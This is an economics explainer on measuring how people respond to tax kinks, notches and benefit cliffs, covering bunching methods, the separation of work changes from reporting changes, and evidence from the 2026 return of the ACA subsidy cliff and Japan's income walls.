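Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, model this by having each person pick the best of a limited set of randomly scattered possible incomes. This produces a tent-shaped pile-up with long tails around a kink instead of a single spike. Some people in the tails fall outside the marked-off zone, so the analyst treats them as part of the undisturbed distribution, which raises the fitted curve. The error can be serious because it applies to every bin in the zone. Suppose the zone in the Cypriot example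 were ten bins wide and the curve came out at 105 people per bin instead of 100. The count of extra people would fall from 104 to 54, and the estimated elasticity would fall by about half.

In simulations where Anagol and colleagues knew the true elasticity, the usual method underestimated it by up to 50 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals, which should miss the true value about 5 percent of the time, missed it in more than 90 percent of the simulations in some set-ups. The simulated people behaved as the model assumes, so these figures illustrate how large the error can be but don't estimate the error in published studies. The usual method also gave lower estimates in real data on small businesses in South Africa. Anagol and colleagues' own method, which uses the spread of the pile-up as well as its size, gives elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 at the middle and upper tax kinks, about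 twice what the usual method gives.

This error is separate from the friction in Pakistan, which kept people from joining the pile-up, because here people have responded and the analyst fails to count them. Both problems push the estimate down, so a low elasticity estimated from a kink is weaker evidence that people do not respond to taxes than a high one is that they do.

### Elasticities from tax reforms

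Before bunching became popular, economists mostly estimated the elasticity by comparing people before and after a tax reform. Blomquist and colleagues report that earlier studies mostly found elasticities between one and three, while later ones found values between zero and one, with 0.4 often cited as a benchmark.

A recent example is *Substitution and Income Effects of Labor Income Taxation* (Graber, Håvarstein and colleagues, 2026), which studies Norway's 2006 cut in marginal tax rates on middle and high incomes. The top rate on earnings fell from 55.3 to 47.8 percent. The researchers compared the earnings growth of employees who had earned enough to benefit with that of employees who had not. The two groups might have diverged without the reform, partly because people who have had an unusually good year tend to earn less afterward. So the researchers measured the same difference over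 earlier years without a reform and subtracted it.

The reform raised the share of extra income people kept by an estimated 5.04 percent and their earnings by 1.05 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an average elasticity of 0.21. Applying the same procedure to an earlier period, as if a reform had happened then, gave 0.001, close to the zero expected if the method works. The elasticity rises steeply with income, from less than 0.1 at the median to 0.35 at the 90th percentile. This variation explains why a more common version of the method gave only 0.16. That version compares people who received large tax cuts with people who received small ones, which biases the estimate if the two groups differ in how strongly they respond.

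*Identification and Estimation of Labor Supply Elasticities from Kinked Budget Sets* (Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues, 2026) appeared a few weeks after the reform study and shares two of its researchers, Håvarstein and Mogstad. It uses bunching among self-employed Norwegians near the kink where the top tax bracket begins. Dutz and colleagues estimate the compensated elasticity, which is the response to the tax rate alone, leaving out the effect of being richer or poorer. They put its average at no more than 0.161, or 0.073 if being richer or poorer has no effect on how much people work. The reform study's estimate of the same elasticity is about 0.45 at the 90th percentile.

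Graber and colleagues find that taxes on earnings do substantial economic damage and that lower top rates would bring in more revenue, while Dutz and colleagues find that the damage is low. Friction might explain the disagreement. The bunching model assumes that people can choose their incomes exactly, and at a kink most of them gain very little by doing so. A large tax cut gives people more reason to act, and they can benefit without landing on a particular income. The difference in who was studied does not explain the disagreement, since self-employed people usually bunch more than employees. Dutz and colleagues also had to estimate the missing curve by extending a fitted one across the gap, so the objection of Blomquist and colleagues applies to their bounds too.

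The reform estimate therefore seems the better guide to how a change in tax rates will affect earnings over several years, but a count from a similar threshold is more useful for predicting how many people will gather at a new one, because it already includes the friction. In some cases the forecaster doesn't need an elasticity at all. Moore proposes a way to predict the revenue effect of changing tax brackets directly from the amount of bunching at the existing ones.

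### Checking an estimate

A reader can test a bunching estimate in several ways without access to the data. The easiest is to multiply the excess mass by the bin width before comparing it with other estimates. An excess mass of 1.04 in 50-pound bins is the same response as 0.52 in 100-pound bins, so halving the bin width can make the same pile-up look twice as large.

The next check is whether the threshold is a round number, because a study that ignores rounding will overstate the response. Almost 60 percent of self-employed Pakistanis reported their income in whole thousands of rupees, and reports spiked at 250,000 although no tax changed there. Kleven and Waseem corrected for this by subtracting the bunching at equally round incomes without a notch.

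Another rule that applies at the same income may cause some of the pile-up. Pakistani wage earners with less than 500,000 rupees could often skip filing a tax return, and a small pile-up remained at that income after the tax notch had gone. In Cyprus, people had to file once their income before deductions passed the figure at which the tax began. Mavrokonstantis and Seibold found that 92 percent of the bunchers had incomes before deductions above that figure and so had to file anyway, which means the filing rule could not explain most of the pile-up.

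The most convincing evidence is a pile-up that follows the threshold when it moves. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* describes a Pakistani company tax under which most firms paid 35 percent of their profits or 0.5 percent of their sales, whichever was more. The two amounts are equal when profits are 1.43 percent of sales. Firms bunched there with an excess mass of 4.44, which a preference for round numbers can't explain. In 2008 the government suspended the tax on sales, and the excess mass fell to 0.02. The government restored the tax at its old rate in 2009 and doubled it to 1 percent in 2010. The pile-up then moved to the new kink, where profits were 2.86 percent of sales.

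Where the threshold has never moved, the reader has to rely on the author's choices in drawing the curve. A good study repeats the estimate with wider and narrower zones, different bins and different polynomials. Mavrokonstantis and Seibold did this and got similar results each time. If the results vary a lot, the range of estimates is more informative than the preferred one. The number of people in the pile-up also matters. Huang shows that the usual confidence interval becomes unreliable when there are very few, and that in a sample with no bunchers the estimated elasticity is exactly zero, with no margin of error.

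Finally, the people in the data may have little in common with the people whose behavior is being forecast. Only about 2 percent of working-age Pakistanis were registered for income tax, and the notches that Kleven and Waseem studied mostly affected better-off filers. Graber and colleagues left out students, people on pensions or unemployment benefits, and roughly the lowest-paid 15 percent. Neither study observed many people in Dana's position, with a low hourly wage and a child-care grant to lose.

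## Separating changes in work from changes in reporting

A count of people near a threshold is based on the income they reported. As with Dana's $31,900, that figure could be the same whether they worked less, claimed a larger deduction, moved income into another year or hid some of it. The cause affects both the cost and the remedy, since audits can find hidden income but can't make people work more.

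### What each response costs

Suppose a tax takes 20 percent of income below a threshold and 40 percent of income above it. Four people would each have reported $1,000 above the threshold if the rate had stayed at 20 percent. Instead, each reports income exactly at the threshold.

| What the person did | Work lost | Tax lost, compared with paying 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Worked less | $1,000 | $400 |
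| Paid $1,000 into a pension | None | $400 now, less any tax on the pension later |
| Moved $1,000 into a year when income is below the line | None | $200 |
| Hid $1,000 | None | $400, unless an auditor finds it |

The person who worked less gained free time. It must be worth between $600 and $800 to her, because she would have given it up at a tax rate of 20 percent but not at 40. The work was worth $1,000 to her employer, so society is $200 to $400 worse off. The person who hid income also cost the treasury $400, but he still has the money. Other taxpayers have to make up the lost revenue, which is unfair to them, but the only waste is his trouble and the auditors' time.

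A forecaster who mistakes hidden income for lost work will overestimate both the economic damage from a tax and the extra work that a tax cut would produce.

### Income that people report themselves

The EITC, the American wage supplement for low earners, first rises with earnings and later falls. A parent with one child gets 34 cents of credit for each extra dollar up to the first kink, where the credit reaches its maximum. If the dollar comes from self-employment, she owes about 14 cents of payroll tax on it. She therefore gains by declaring it, even if the tax office would never have found out about it.

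Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found clear bunching around this kink, but only among the self-employed. They may be changing how much they work or only how much income they report. A self-employed house cleaner can take on or refuse one more client, while a cashier works scheduled hours. The cleaner also reports her own income to the tax authority, while the cashier's employer reports his. Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion can account for the pattern, which makes evasion plausible but doesn't rule out a change in work.

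Kuka (2014), in *EITC and the Self-employed*, compared estimates from two data sets in which people had different incentives to misreport. The comparison suggests that the bunching is mainly due to noncompliance, and that self-employed people adjust their actual work about as much as employees do. If so, the elasticity of 0.77 that Saez's method gives for married self-employed people mostly measures how they report their income.

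Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2025), in *New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?*, compared parents whose first child was born just before the new year with parents whose first child was born just after it. A child born on December 31 counts toward the parents' credit for the whole year, while a child born a day later counts only from the next year. The parents have already done the year's work before they know on which side of the new year the birth will fall, so a difference between the two groups' tax returns should come from reporting alone. Parents of the December babies were more likely to report self-employment. In an earlier draft, Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2022) put the difference at 1.5 percentage points in the years since 2010. By 2014 it was more than 5 points among parents whose wages were low enough for extra income to raise their credit. The two groups did not differ in what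 employers and business clients reported about them.

Only a small minority of these extra reports landed at the kink, so counting only the people who bunched there would have missed most of the response. Some parents may have invented the income, but others may have declared real income, such as babysitting money, for the first time, which would make their tax returns more accurate. About a third of Americans say they have some informal income.

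The lower notch in the premium tax credit, at 100 percent of the FPL in states that have not expanded Medicaid, also rewards people for reporting more income. Kucko, Rinz and Solow (2018), in *Labor Market Effects of the Affordable Care Act*, found bunching around the line in US tax returns, again only among people with self-employment income. They then linked the returns to a large census survey with questions about work, and found that reported income had moved toward the line without a matching change in work.

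Suppose a self-employed cleaner of 60 makes a profit of $15,000 in 2026, when a single person needs $15,650 to qualify for the credit. If she leaves $700 of expenses off her tax return, her reported profit rises to $15,700. She owes about $100 more in self-employment tax but gets a credit that covers most of a premium like Ruth's $15,914. She could also earn the $700 by cleaning for perhaps an extra hour a week, which a survey could miss. The linked data are therefore better evidence against a large change in work than against a small one.

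Business owners can also bunch by moving income between years. Suppose a Danish shop owner makes 320,000 kroner one year and 240,000 the next, with a tax threshold at 280,000. If he leaves 40,000 in the business in the good year and takes it out in the bad one, he reports exactly 280,000 both times. This is legal and requires no change in effort, as the University of Copenhagen's *Daniel le Maire og Bertel Schjerning får optaget artikel* (2013) explains. In *Tax bunching, income shifting and self-employment*, le Maire and Schjerning (2013) found that such shifting accounts for more than half of the bunching among Denmark's self-employed. The estimated elasticity falls from 0.43–0.53 to 0.14–0.20 once shifting is taken into account. The remaining response is well above zero, but some of it could be evasion.

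### Evidence that work changes too

Real changes in work are easier to identify among employees because their employers report their pay. *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2009) uses the tax records of Danish employees from 1994 to 2001. About a quarter of them paid the top rate of tax. Entering the top bracket reduced the amount an employee kept of each additional krone by about 30 percent, compared with only about 10 percent for the middle bracket, which began at a lower income.

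Employees bunched at the top kink with an excess mass of 0.81, measured in bins of 1,000 kroner. If they had been equally responsive at the middle kink, the excess mass there would have been 0.16, but it was only 0.06. To test whether this was because higher earners care more about tax, Chetty and colleagues followed people who were near the top kink in one year and near the middle kink two years later. The same people bunched at the top kink but not at the middle one, probably because finding different hours or a different job takes effort, and only the larger kink made it worthwhile.

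Employers did some of the adjusting for their employees. Most Danish employees had few deductions, so they reached the top bracket at about the same salary, and schoolteachers' salaries clustered sharply there. The salaries of teachers with deductions of more than 20,000 kroner clustered there too, even though these teachers wouldn't owe the top tax until they earned at least 20,000 more. Their pay stopped at that salary because unions and employers negotiated it for the whole occupation, and most of their colleagues did benefit from staying below the top bracket. Chetty and colleagues suggest that teachers at this salary bargain for lighter teaching loads or more vacation instead of higher pay.

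A less common threshold had no such effect. About 3 percent of employees paid the maximum deductible amount, roughly 33,000 kroner, into a pension, so they reached the top bracket at a salary 33,000 kroner higher. Some employees with large deductions bunched at that salary, but those with smaller deductions did not. Employers seem to design jobs around a threshold that most of their staff share, but not around one that affects only a few.

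Taken at face value, the Danish pile-up implies an elasticity of about 0.01. Chetty and colleagues nevertheless argue that the economy-wide elasticity, which measures how average hours among people with jobs respond to differences in tax rates between economies, is at least 0.34. Their argument depends on what people lose by not adjusting. If the true elasticity were tiny, even slightly wrong hours would bother people a lot, so they would adjust at small kinks as well as large ones, which they do not. With a larger elasticity, people lose little by being somewhat off their ideal hours. At 0.34, an employee who ignores the top kink altogether loses less than 2 percent of consumption, so modest obstacles are enough to stop most people from adjusting.

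Chetty and colleagues assume that friction costs people no more than 5 percent of their consumption a year on average. Under that limit, 0.34 is the smallest elasticity that reproduces the pile-ups at both kinks. It is not a hard floor, because it depends on the assumed limit. In one of their calculations, where finding exactly the right job costs 7 percent of consumption instead of 4.9, the elasticity that fits is 0.24. Either figure is more than ten times the elasticity estimated from the pile-up alone.

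A permanent nationwide change gives employers time and reason to redesign jobs, so people's hours should eventually change by more than a pile-up at a threshold suggests. A forecaster can rely on the direction of that difference more than on its estimated size.

We can be less sure that the Danish bunching came entirely from changes in work. Danish audits have found almost no evasion in wages, and pension contributions explained less than 15 percent of the bunching. But the records did not include hours, so Chetty and colleagues could not rule out that employees took perks instead of some of their pay or delayed it. Taking perks would do about as much economic harm as working shorter hours, because an employee who accepts a nicer office to avoid tax gets something worth less to her than it cost.

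Some employees delay pay to lower their tax. Denmark cut its top marginal tax rate from 63 to 56 percent in January 2010, seven months after parliament passed the law, and employers could legally hold back wages from late 2009 until the new year. In *Tax Reforms and Intertemporal Shifting of Wage Income*, Kreiner, Leth-Petersen and Skov used monthly payroll records to identify delayed pay. Among employees with a tax reason to delay pay, average pay was nearly 10 percent higher than expected in January and correspondingly lower in November and December. Fewer than 5 percent of them shifted any pay, but those who did moved large amounts. Yearly data gave an elasticity of 0.1, which fell almost to zero once the researchers removed the shifted pay.

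This weakens the case that work itself changed at the Danish kinks, but does not overturn it. A tax cut gives everyone in the top bracket a reason to delay pay until January, whereas at a permanent kink only people who expect to be below it next year gain by delaying. Delayed pay also can't easily explain why teachers with large deductions bunched at a threshold that did not affect them. The near-zero elasticity covers only the first months after the reform, when employers had had little time to change the jobs they offered.

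### Owner-managers, the self-employed and part-time staff in Britain

British records let researchers compare people with different amounts of control over their income. The table gives average elasticities at the higher-rate income tax threshold between 1995 and 2014, and for low-paid employees at a separate payroll tax threshold.

| Group | Elasticity | What they can adjust most easily |
|---|---|---|
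| Company owner-managers | 0.078 | When the company pays out its profit |
| Self-employed | 0.046 | Their hours and their own accounts |
| Employees near the higher-rate threshold | About 0 | Very little |
| Low-paid employees near the payroll tax threshold | About 0.1 to 0.2, corrected for friction | Shifts in part-time jobs |

The low-paid employees may not have been more responsive than the owner-managers, because only the employees' figure is corrected for friction. The owner-managers' elasticity had also risen to about 0.2 by 2013–14, while that of the self-employed had fallen almost to zero. Linked personal and company tax returns show that owner-managers respond largely by leaving profit in the company, so their bunching is weak evidence of how much they work.

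Until 1999, the low-paid employees faced a notch in National Insurance, the British payroll tax. They owed nothing if they earned less than a weekly limit, but once they passed it, they owed a percentage of their earnings, including the part below the limit. In the early 1980s, crossing the limit cost an employee up to 9 percent of earnings and the employer another 10.45 percent. Even so, about 75 to 90 percent of the employees who should have moved below the limit stayed above it.

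Those who did move were mostly part-timers. Bunching was strong in shops and hospitality, where shifts are flexible, and absent in the public sector. Men and women in part-time jobs responded about equally. This pattern looks like a change in work, although the employer also saved tax, so it had a reason to help disguise some of the pay. The survey behind these figures recorded hours, but the estimates were too imprecise to show how much of the fall in earnings came from shorter hours and how much from lower hourly pay.

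### Telling the channels apart

An analyst who has found a pile-up can narrow down its cause with four checks.

1. **Separate people by who reports their income.** If employees bunch as well as the self-employed, simple misreporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If only the self-employed bunch, the cause is still open because they also have more control over their hours. The analyst then needs something that changes the incentive after the work is done, such as a birth at the end of the year.
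2. **Add deductions back to income.** When Chetty and colleagues added back pension contributions, the excess mass fell from 0.81 to 0.48, which seems to blame pensions for 40 percent of the bunching. But about 30 percent of employees had contributions large enough to move them away from the line in the new graph, even if they had reached it by changing their work. Dividing 0.48 by the remaining 70 percent gives 0.69, so pensions explain only about 15 percent.
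3. **Link the records to hours.** If hours fall in proportion to income, people are working less. If hours stay the same, the analyst should look at reporting, timing and hourly pay. The hours should come from a source that has no effect on the person's tax or benefits, and the sample must be large enough to detect a small change.
4. **Follow the same people over time.** A low December followed by a high January suggests delayed pay. Some people's pay swings like this by chance, so Kreiner and colleagues compared the turn of the year with other pairs of months. For business owners, the analyst should also check how much profit stays in the business.

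The results of these checks can greatly change a forecast. Suppose 1,000 people each report $1,000 less because of the 40 percent tax rate described earlier. If they all work less, the economy loses $1 million of work and the treasury loses $400,000 in tax. If instead 300 work less and 700 move income to a lower-taxed year, the losses are $300,000 of work and $260,000 in tax.

Checks of this kind cannot be used to determine whether newly reported income is real. A parent who declares genuine babysitting income and one who invents it look the same in the records, and only an audit can distinguish them.

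### What automated matching would catch

Data matching compares a person's claim with another organization's records, and it works best on facts those records already contain. In October 2026, the US government said it had ended marketplace subsidies for about 189,000 people who had other public coverage or were listed as dead (Grossi, 2026, *ACA Subsidies End for 189,000 Duplicate or Deceased Enrollees*). About 120,000 of them were also enrolled in Medicaid. Nobody had to work out these people's income to find them. Matching against payroll records would similarly expose a claimant who left out wages from an employer.

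Self-employment income is harder to verify. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2025), which oversees the insurance marketplaces, proposed checking applicants who expect an income of at least 100 percent of the FPL when official records show less. CMS's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act, Exchange Pre-Eligibility Verification* (2026) proposes further changes to how marketplaces verify eligibility. Checking income against official records could stop a self-employed cleaner from overstating her expected income on the application. But if the record is last year's tax return, she reported that income herself too, so a match shows only that her reports are consistent.

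American firms tell the tax office what they pay contractors, so software can spot payments a contractor leaves out. Contractors report their own expenses, though, and can raise or lower their profit by changing them. A program could flag expenses that are unusual for the trade, but somebody would have to look at the receipts to learn whether they were false.

Matching records doesn't stop lawful responses. Denmark had monthly pay records for every employee in 2009, and people still moved their pay into January. A complete record of pension contributions or retained profits would only confirm that they were real. Matching also can't reverse someone's decision to turn down a shift.

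Making income harder to hide could even lead people to turn down more work. If Dana can no longer hide $1,000 of babysitting money to stay below her child-care limit, she may stop babysitting. The pile-up of reported incomes just below the limit would look the same, but the economy would lose her work. Most people might instead stop responding to the threshold, since the excess mass at Denmark's top tax kink was 18.4 among the self-employed and only 0.81 among employees. But each person has little at stake at a tax kink, while Dana would lose a $4,000 grant, so she has a much stronger reason to find another way to stay below the limit.

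## Judging the size of responses to benefit cliffs

Most of the pile-ups economists have measured are at tax thresholds, where each person has little to gain by adjusting their income. A benefit cliff can cost a household thousands of dollars, so forecasters can't assume people will respond to it the same way. Ruth's cliff in the premium tax credit, at 400 percent of the FPL, is a good test case because researchers can compare behavior around the same income line with and without the cliff. It existed from 2014 to 2020, Congress suspended it from 2021 to 2025, and it returned in January 2026.

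### The marketplace cliff in its first years

The loss at the cliff was smaller when the tax credit was new. Magne (2019), in *The Effects of the Affordable Care Act Advance Premium Tax Credits*, calculated that in 2014 a couple aged 62 would have lost about $9,000 by earning slightly over the limit, while a single person of 35 would have lost nothing. By 2018, rising premiums had pushed the average loss for an older couple to almost $20,000. The loss also varied by location. In 2014, crossing the limit cost a couple of about 50 an extra $208 a month in Fayette County, Pennsylvania, and $1,263 a month in Hot Springs, Wyoming.

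Many people near the line therefore had no reason to avoid it. Among households near 400 percent of the FPL whose employers offered no insurance, between 40 and 60 percent had no credit to lose from 2014 to 2016. A forecaster who assumed that everyone near the line faced the average loss would predict responses from households that faced no cliff and would understate the incentive for the older couples who did.

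*Income Responses to the Affordable Care Act* (Heim, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) is the main study of tax returns around this cliff. In an early summary from June 2016, Heim and colleagues reported that incomes bunched just below the line in 2014, but only among people who had bought marketplace insurance. The same people had not bunched there in 2013, before the credit existed, so the cliff is the likely cause. Both employees and the self-employed bunched.

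The researchers' explanation of how people got below the line changed over time. In June 2016, they attributed the bunching mainly to larger contributions to individual retirement accounts (IRAs) and had only weak evidence of lower wages. In November, Heim and colleagues described responses through both deductions and labor supply. The published article is cautious about both. According to NewsRx's *New Findings in Healthcare Economics Described from Indiana University* (2021), it reports "suggestive evidence" that deductions drive some of the response and also attributes some of it to reduced labor supply. Some people probably did work less, but the evidence doesn't support treating all of the bunching as lost work.

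Retirement accounts would matter because they let people lower their income for a year after it has ended. Suppose Ruth expected to earn $60,000 in 2026 and finds in January 2027 that she earned $65,000. If she does nothing, she must repay the whole $9,938 that the government advanced to her insurer. But she has until mid-April to contribute to an IRA for 2026, and if her employer has no pension plan, she can deduct the full contribution. If she contributes $2,400, her income falls to $62,600 and she has to repay only $259. She hasn't worked any less, she still owns the $2,400, and she made the decision after she knew her exact income. At her age she can contribute up to $8,600 for 2026, so she could do this with earnings as high as $71,200.

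The November summary gives an income elasticity of 0.5, well above the 0.1 to 0.3 that Kleven and Waseem found for most self-employed Pakistanis. If much of the American response came from IRAs, the 0.5 mostly measures how easily people can lower the income figure on a tax return, and it would be a poor guide to how much less they would work if a tax rate rose.

Even with such an easy way to avoid the cliff, the bunching was modest, and some taxpayers stayed in the dominated range. The estimated elasticity was higher among people who had larger credits to lose, paid a tax preparer, or had received the credit in advance. Heim and colleagues take this as a sign of large adjustment costs. Not knowing about the cliff is probably a large part of those costs, since a tax preparer can tell a client about it and a repayment bill makes it hard to miss. However, people who hire preparers may also have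 more savings to put into an IRA, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of advice.

The 2014 figures probably underestimate the response to today's cliff. The credit was new that year, so few people could have learned the rule from an earlier tax return. The losses were also smaller than they are now.

### A survey that found no clear change in work

Magne looked for changes in work directly, using 2010 to 2017 data from a national survey that followed each household for two years. Magne tested whether households with a larger credit to lose cut their income or hours more than otherwise similar households. The credit they stood to lose differed because of age, family size and location, which people were unlikely to have changed because of the credit.

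For each extra $100 a month at stake, income growth fell by 0.3 percent in one comparison, and weekly work hours fell by 0.11 in another. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Magne also found no clear effect in states that run their own marketplaces, where people tend to know more about the credit.

This is weaker evidence against a response than it may seem. Only 685 households in the data were near the line and had no offer of employer insurance, and Magne got that many only by counting everyone between 300 and 500 percent of the FPL as near the line. For a single person in 2026, that range would be $46,950 to $78,250. Someone earning $50,000 has no reason to turn down a shift because of a line at $62,600, and including many such people pulls the average response toward zero, as Magne acknowledges.

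The results for people leaving work altogether show how imprecise the study is. For each extra $100 a month at stake, the estimated chance that an adult in the household stopped working rose by 4 percentage points. At that rate, an older couple with $500 a month to lose would be 20 points more likely to have someone quit, which would be an enormous effect. Yet this estimate was not statistically significant either, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect.

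The two studies are compatible because a survey of earnings and hours would not detect someone who got below the threshold by contributing to an IRA.

### The cliff returns in 2026

For 2026, 23.1 million people signed up for marketplace plans, over a million fewer than for 2025. Sign-ups by people between 400 and 500 percent of the FPL fell by 44 percent, or more than 321,000, according to KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026). This group made up 3 percent of sign-ups in 2025 but 27 percent of the decline. Sign-ups by people between 300 and 400 percent of the FPL rose.

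These figures are totals for two separate years, so they don't show how many people moved from one side of the line to the other. Someone in the higher group in 2025 could have left it in several ways.

- **Dropping insurance.** She sees the full price and doesn't sign up.
- **Lowering her income.** She works less, pays more into a retirement or health savings account, or moves income to another year.
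- **Predicting a lower income.** She expects about $63,000, writes $62,000 on the application, and hopes to sort it out later.
- **Leaving the income records.** She buys a plan at full price, but the marketplace no longer records her income.

Many people dropped insurance. In a KFF survey from early 2026, 9 percent of the previous year's marketplace enrollees had become uninsured. ACA Signups' *Final 2026 Open Enrollment Report* found that sign-ups fell by 27 percent among people above 500 percent of the FPL. Those people lost their credits too, but they would have had to cut their incomes by more than a fifth to get them back, so most of them probably did not try. In New Mexico, where the state temporarily replaced all the lost federal help, sign-ups rose by 18 percent.

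The change in record-keeping has received less attention. Marketplaces ask for income only when someone requests financial help. A person at 450 percent of the FPL had good reason to request it in 2025 but usually not in 2026. A few state marketplaces also put people who report an income too high for help into the "other/unknown" category. Nationally, that category grew from about 912,000 people to 1.08 million.

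Connecticut shows how misleading this could be. Its recorded enrollment above the line fell by more than 90 percent. But total sign-ups there rose by 2 percent, and the state was replacing part of the lost credit for people between 400 and 500 percent of the FPL, according to CBPP's *Higher Marketplace Premiums Take a Toll on Enrollment and on Marketplace Enrollees*. A change in how the marketplace classified these buyers is a more likely explanation than nine in ten of them leaving or cutting their incomes.

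Charles Gaba, the health policy analyst who runs ACA Signups, estimates that up to about 250,000 people lowered their reported income below 400 percent of the FPL, for example by paying into retirement and health savings accounts. If so, the real loss of customers between 400 and 500 percent of the FPL could have been as small as 70,000. This is only one analyst's estimate, but a rough calculation can test whether it is plausible.

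A fall of 321,000, or 44 percent, means that about 730,000 people were in the group between 400 and 500 percent of the FPL in 2025. If they dropped insurance at the same 27 percent rate as people above 500 percent, about 197,000 would have dropped it, leaving roughly 125,000 who lowered their actual or predicted incomes. That estimate depends heavily on which group the 168,000 extra people of unknown income came from. If they all came from above 500 percent, the higher-income group really shrank by only about 8 percent, and applying that rate instead leaves about 260,000 people to explain. If they all came from between 400 and 500 percent, people dropping insurance could account for the entire remaining fall, without anyone having moved below the line.

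The sign-up figures are consistent with anything from zero to slightly more than Gaba's estimate. The higher numbers are less likely because people just above the line probably dropped insurance at a higher rate than richer buyers, since they lost larger credits and had less money to pay the full price. The line also rose, from $60,240 to $62,600 for a single person, so someone with a steady income of $61,000 moved into the lower group without doing anything.

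Public data on who paid for coverage cannot show how strongly people responded to the returning cliff, because they do not break down paid enrollment by income. About 86 percent of January enrollees in the individual insurance market paid their first premium, and KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* describes the later fall in coverage. Comparing states provides only weak evidence. KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* suggests that the cliff may help explain a 27 percent fall in enrollment in Minnesota, where a separate programme covers poorer people and marketplace buyers are relatively well off. But paid enrollment fell by 32 percent in Ohio and Oklahoma, which have no such programme.

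### What tax returns for 2026 could settle

People will file their 2026 returns in 2027, and those returns will show their final incomes instead of predictions. Researchers who link them to the marketplace applications could tell most of the explanations apart.

| What a person did after 2025 | Final income | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped insurance | Still above the line | No marketplace plan in 2026 |
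| Worked less | At or just below the line | Lower wages on the employer's report |
| Paid into an IRA | At or just below the line | Steady wages, larger deduction |
| Predicted too low an income | Above the line | A bill for the whole advance credit |
| Bought a plan at full price | Above the line | A marketplace plan, no credit |

Researchers should start with everyone who had a marketplace plan in 2025, whether or not they bought one for 2026. If they looked only at 2026 buyers, they would find few people just above the line because people there had dropped their insurance. That would look like the gap that bunching leaves, even if no one had changed their income. A surplus of people just below the line would be better evidence of bunching, especially if 2025 tax returns, from a year without a cliff, show no such surplus.

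The tax returns still won't show for certain whether people worked less, because wages or profits can fall without a drop in hours. Gaba expects some people who tried to stay below the line to fail and have to repay the full credit. If they change their behavior after receiving the bill, the response will be larger in 2027 than in 2026.

### Disability pensions in Austria

The marketplace cliff affects many people who can adjust a deduction. Disability pensions are a harder case because the income limit usually applies to earnings, and many recipients can do only limited work. In Austria, recipients who earn more than a set amount lose part of their pension. *Financial Incentives and Earnings of Disability Insurance Recipients* (Ruh and Staubli, 2019) uses administrative records and finds large, sharp bunching at this limit, but estimates that the elasticity behind it is small.

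Both findings can be true, as they were for wage earners in Pakistan, because a notch gives even people who barely respond to tax rates a good reason to keep their earnings just below it. The bunching shows that many Austrian recipients know where the limit is and can control their earnings, but not that they would work much more if the government raised the limit.

Ruh and Staubli estimate that relaxing the limit would save the government money only if very few additional people joined the programme as a result. To use invented numbers, suppose a higher limit led 1,000 current recipients to earn more, and the government gained €500 a year from each, or €500,000 in total. If each new recipient cost €15,000 a year, 34 of them would wipe out the gain. In general, a count of bunchers leaves out this cost because it includes only people already in the programme, while a more generous limit also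 makes the programme attractive to people outside it.

### Japan's income limits for second earners

In Japan, the best-known limits, which the press calls "income walls", affect married people who earn less than their spouses, mostly women in part-time jobs. An employee's spouse who earns less than 1.3 million yen a year generally gets health insurance and a basic pension without paying contributions. Once she expects to earn more, she has to pay for both. The basic pension contribution alone was about 210,000 yen a year in 2025, or 16 percent of an income of 1.3 million yen, and paying it herself does not increase her basic pension.

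A lower wall stands at about 1.06 million yen. It has applied to people who work at least 20 hours a week at firms with more than 50 employees, and crossing it costs them roughly 15 percent of their pay in contributions. The two walls look similar on a schedule that counts only this year's take-home pay, but contributions at the lower one buy an additional pension linked to earnings, as well as sick pay. Whether people take that into account depends on how much they value a pension that may be decades away.

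Because the walls are fixed, workers who keep their earnings just below them also have to cut their hours when their pay rises. A woman who earns 1,000 yen an hour can work 1,300 hours before she reaches the higher wall. If her wage rises to 1,100 yen, she reaches it after 1,182 hours, so she has to work 9 percent less to stay below it. Employers who raise wages to attract more labor may get fewer hours from these employees.

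The best-known wall, at 1.03 million yen, was where income tax began. It was only a kink for the worker, and her husband's tax deduction shrank gradually. In 2025 Japan raised the starting point for income tax to as much as 1.6 million yen for low earners, and in December of that year party leaders agreed to raise it further, to 1.78 million. These changes don't affect the contributions due at 1.3 million yen, so forecasters who expect married women to increase their earnings freely up to the new tax threshold would be ignoring a larger obstacle below it.

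Other reforms deal with the contributions. A pension law passed in June 2025 abolishes the earnings test behind the 1.06 million yen wall within three years and phases out the exemption for small firms by 2035. The 20-hour rule stays, so a worker who wants to avoid contributions will limit her weekly hours instead of her annual pay. Since April 2026, officials applying the 1.3 million yen limit have generally used the pay in a worker's contract, so unexpected overtime is less likely to push her over it. That should make people more willing to accept an extra shift in December, but it also gives them and their employers a reason to set contract pay just below the limit.

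In a 2021 survey by Japan's labor ministry, about a fifth of married women in part-time jobs said they were limiting their work, and the limit they cited most often was 1.3 million yen. That suggests the thresholds matter to many people, but a forecaster can't tell from it how many more hours they would work if the thresholds disappeared.

### What low-wage workers say they do

An American survey has the same limitation. In late 2023, Roll and colleagues surveyed 2,511 workers with incomes below 250 percent of the federal poverty level. They asked the 1,174 enrolled in at least one of 11 public programmes what they had done to stay eligible, and 21.8 percent reported at least one action.

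| Action taken to keep a benefit | Share of programme participants |
|---|---|
| Did not take extra hours | 11.1% |
| Kept savings below a limit | 9.1% |
| Did not take a raise or promotion | 8.4% |
| Did not take a job offer | 8.3% |
| Asked to be paid less | 2.5% |

Others reported changing their family plans or declining child support. Of those who responded, 57.9 percent reported more than one action, so adding up the rows would count many people more than once. Workers in households that included someone with a disability were more likely to have turned down hours, raises or jobs and to have limited their savings.

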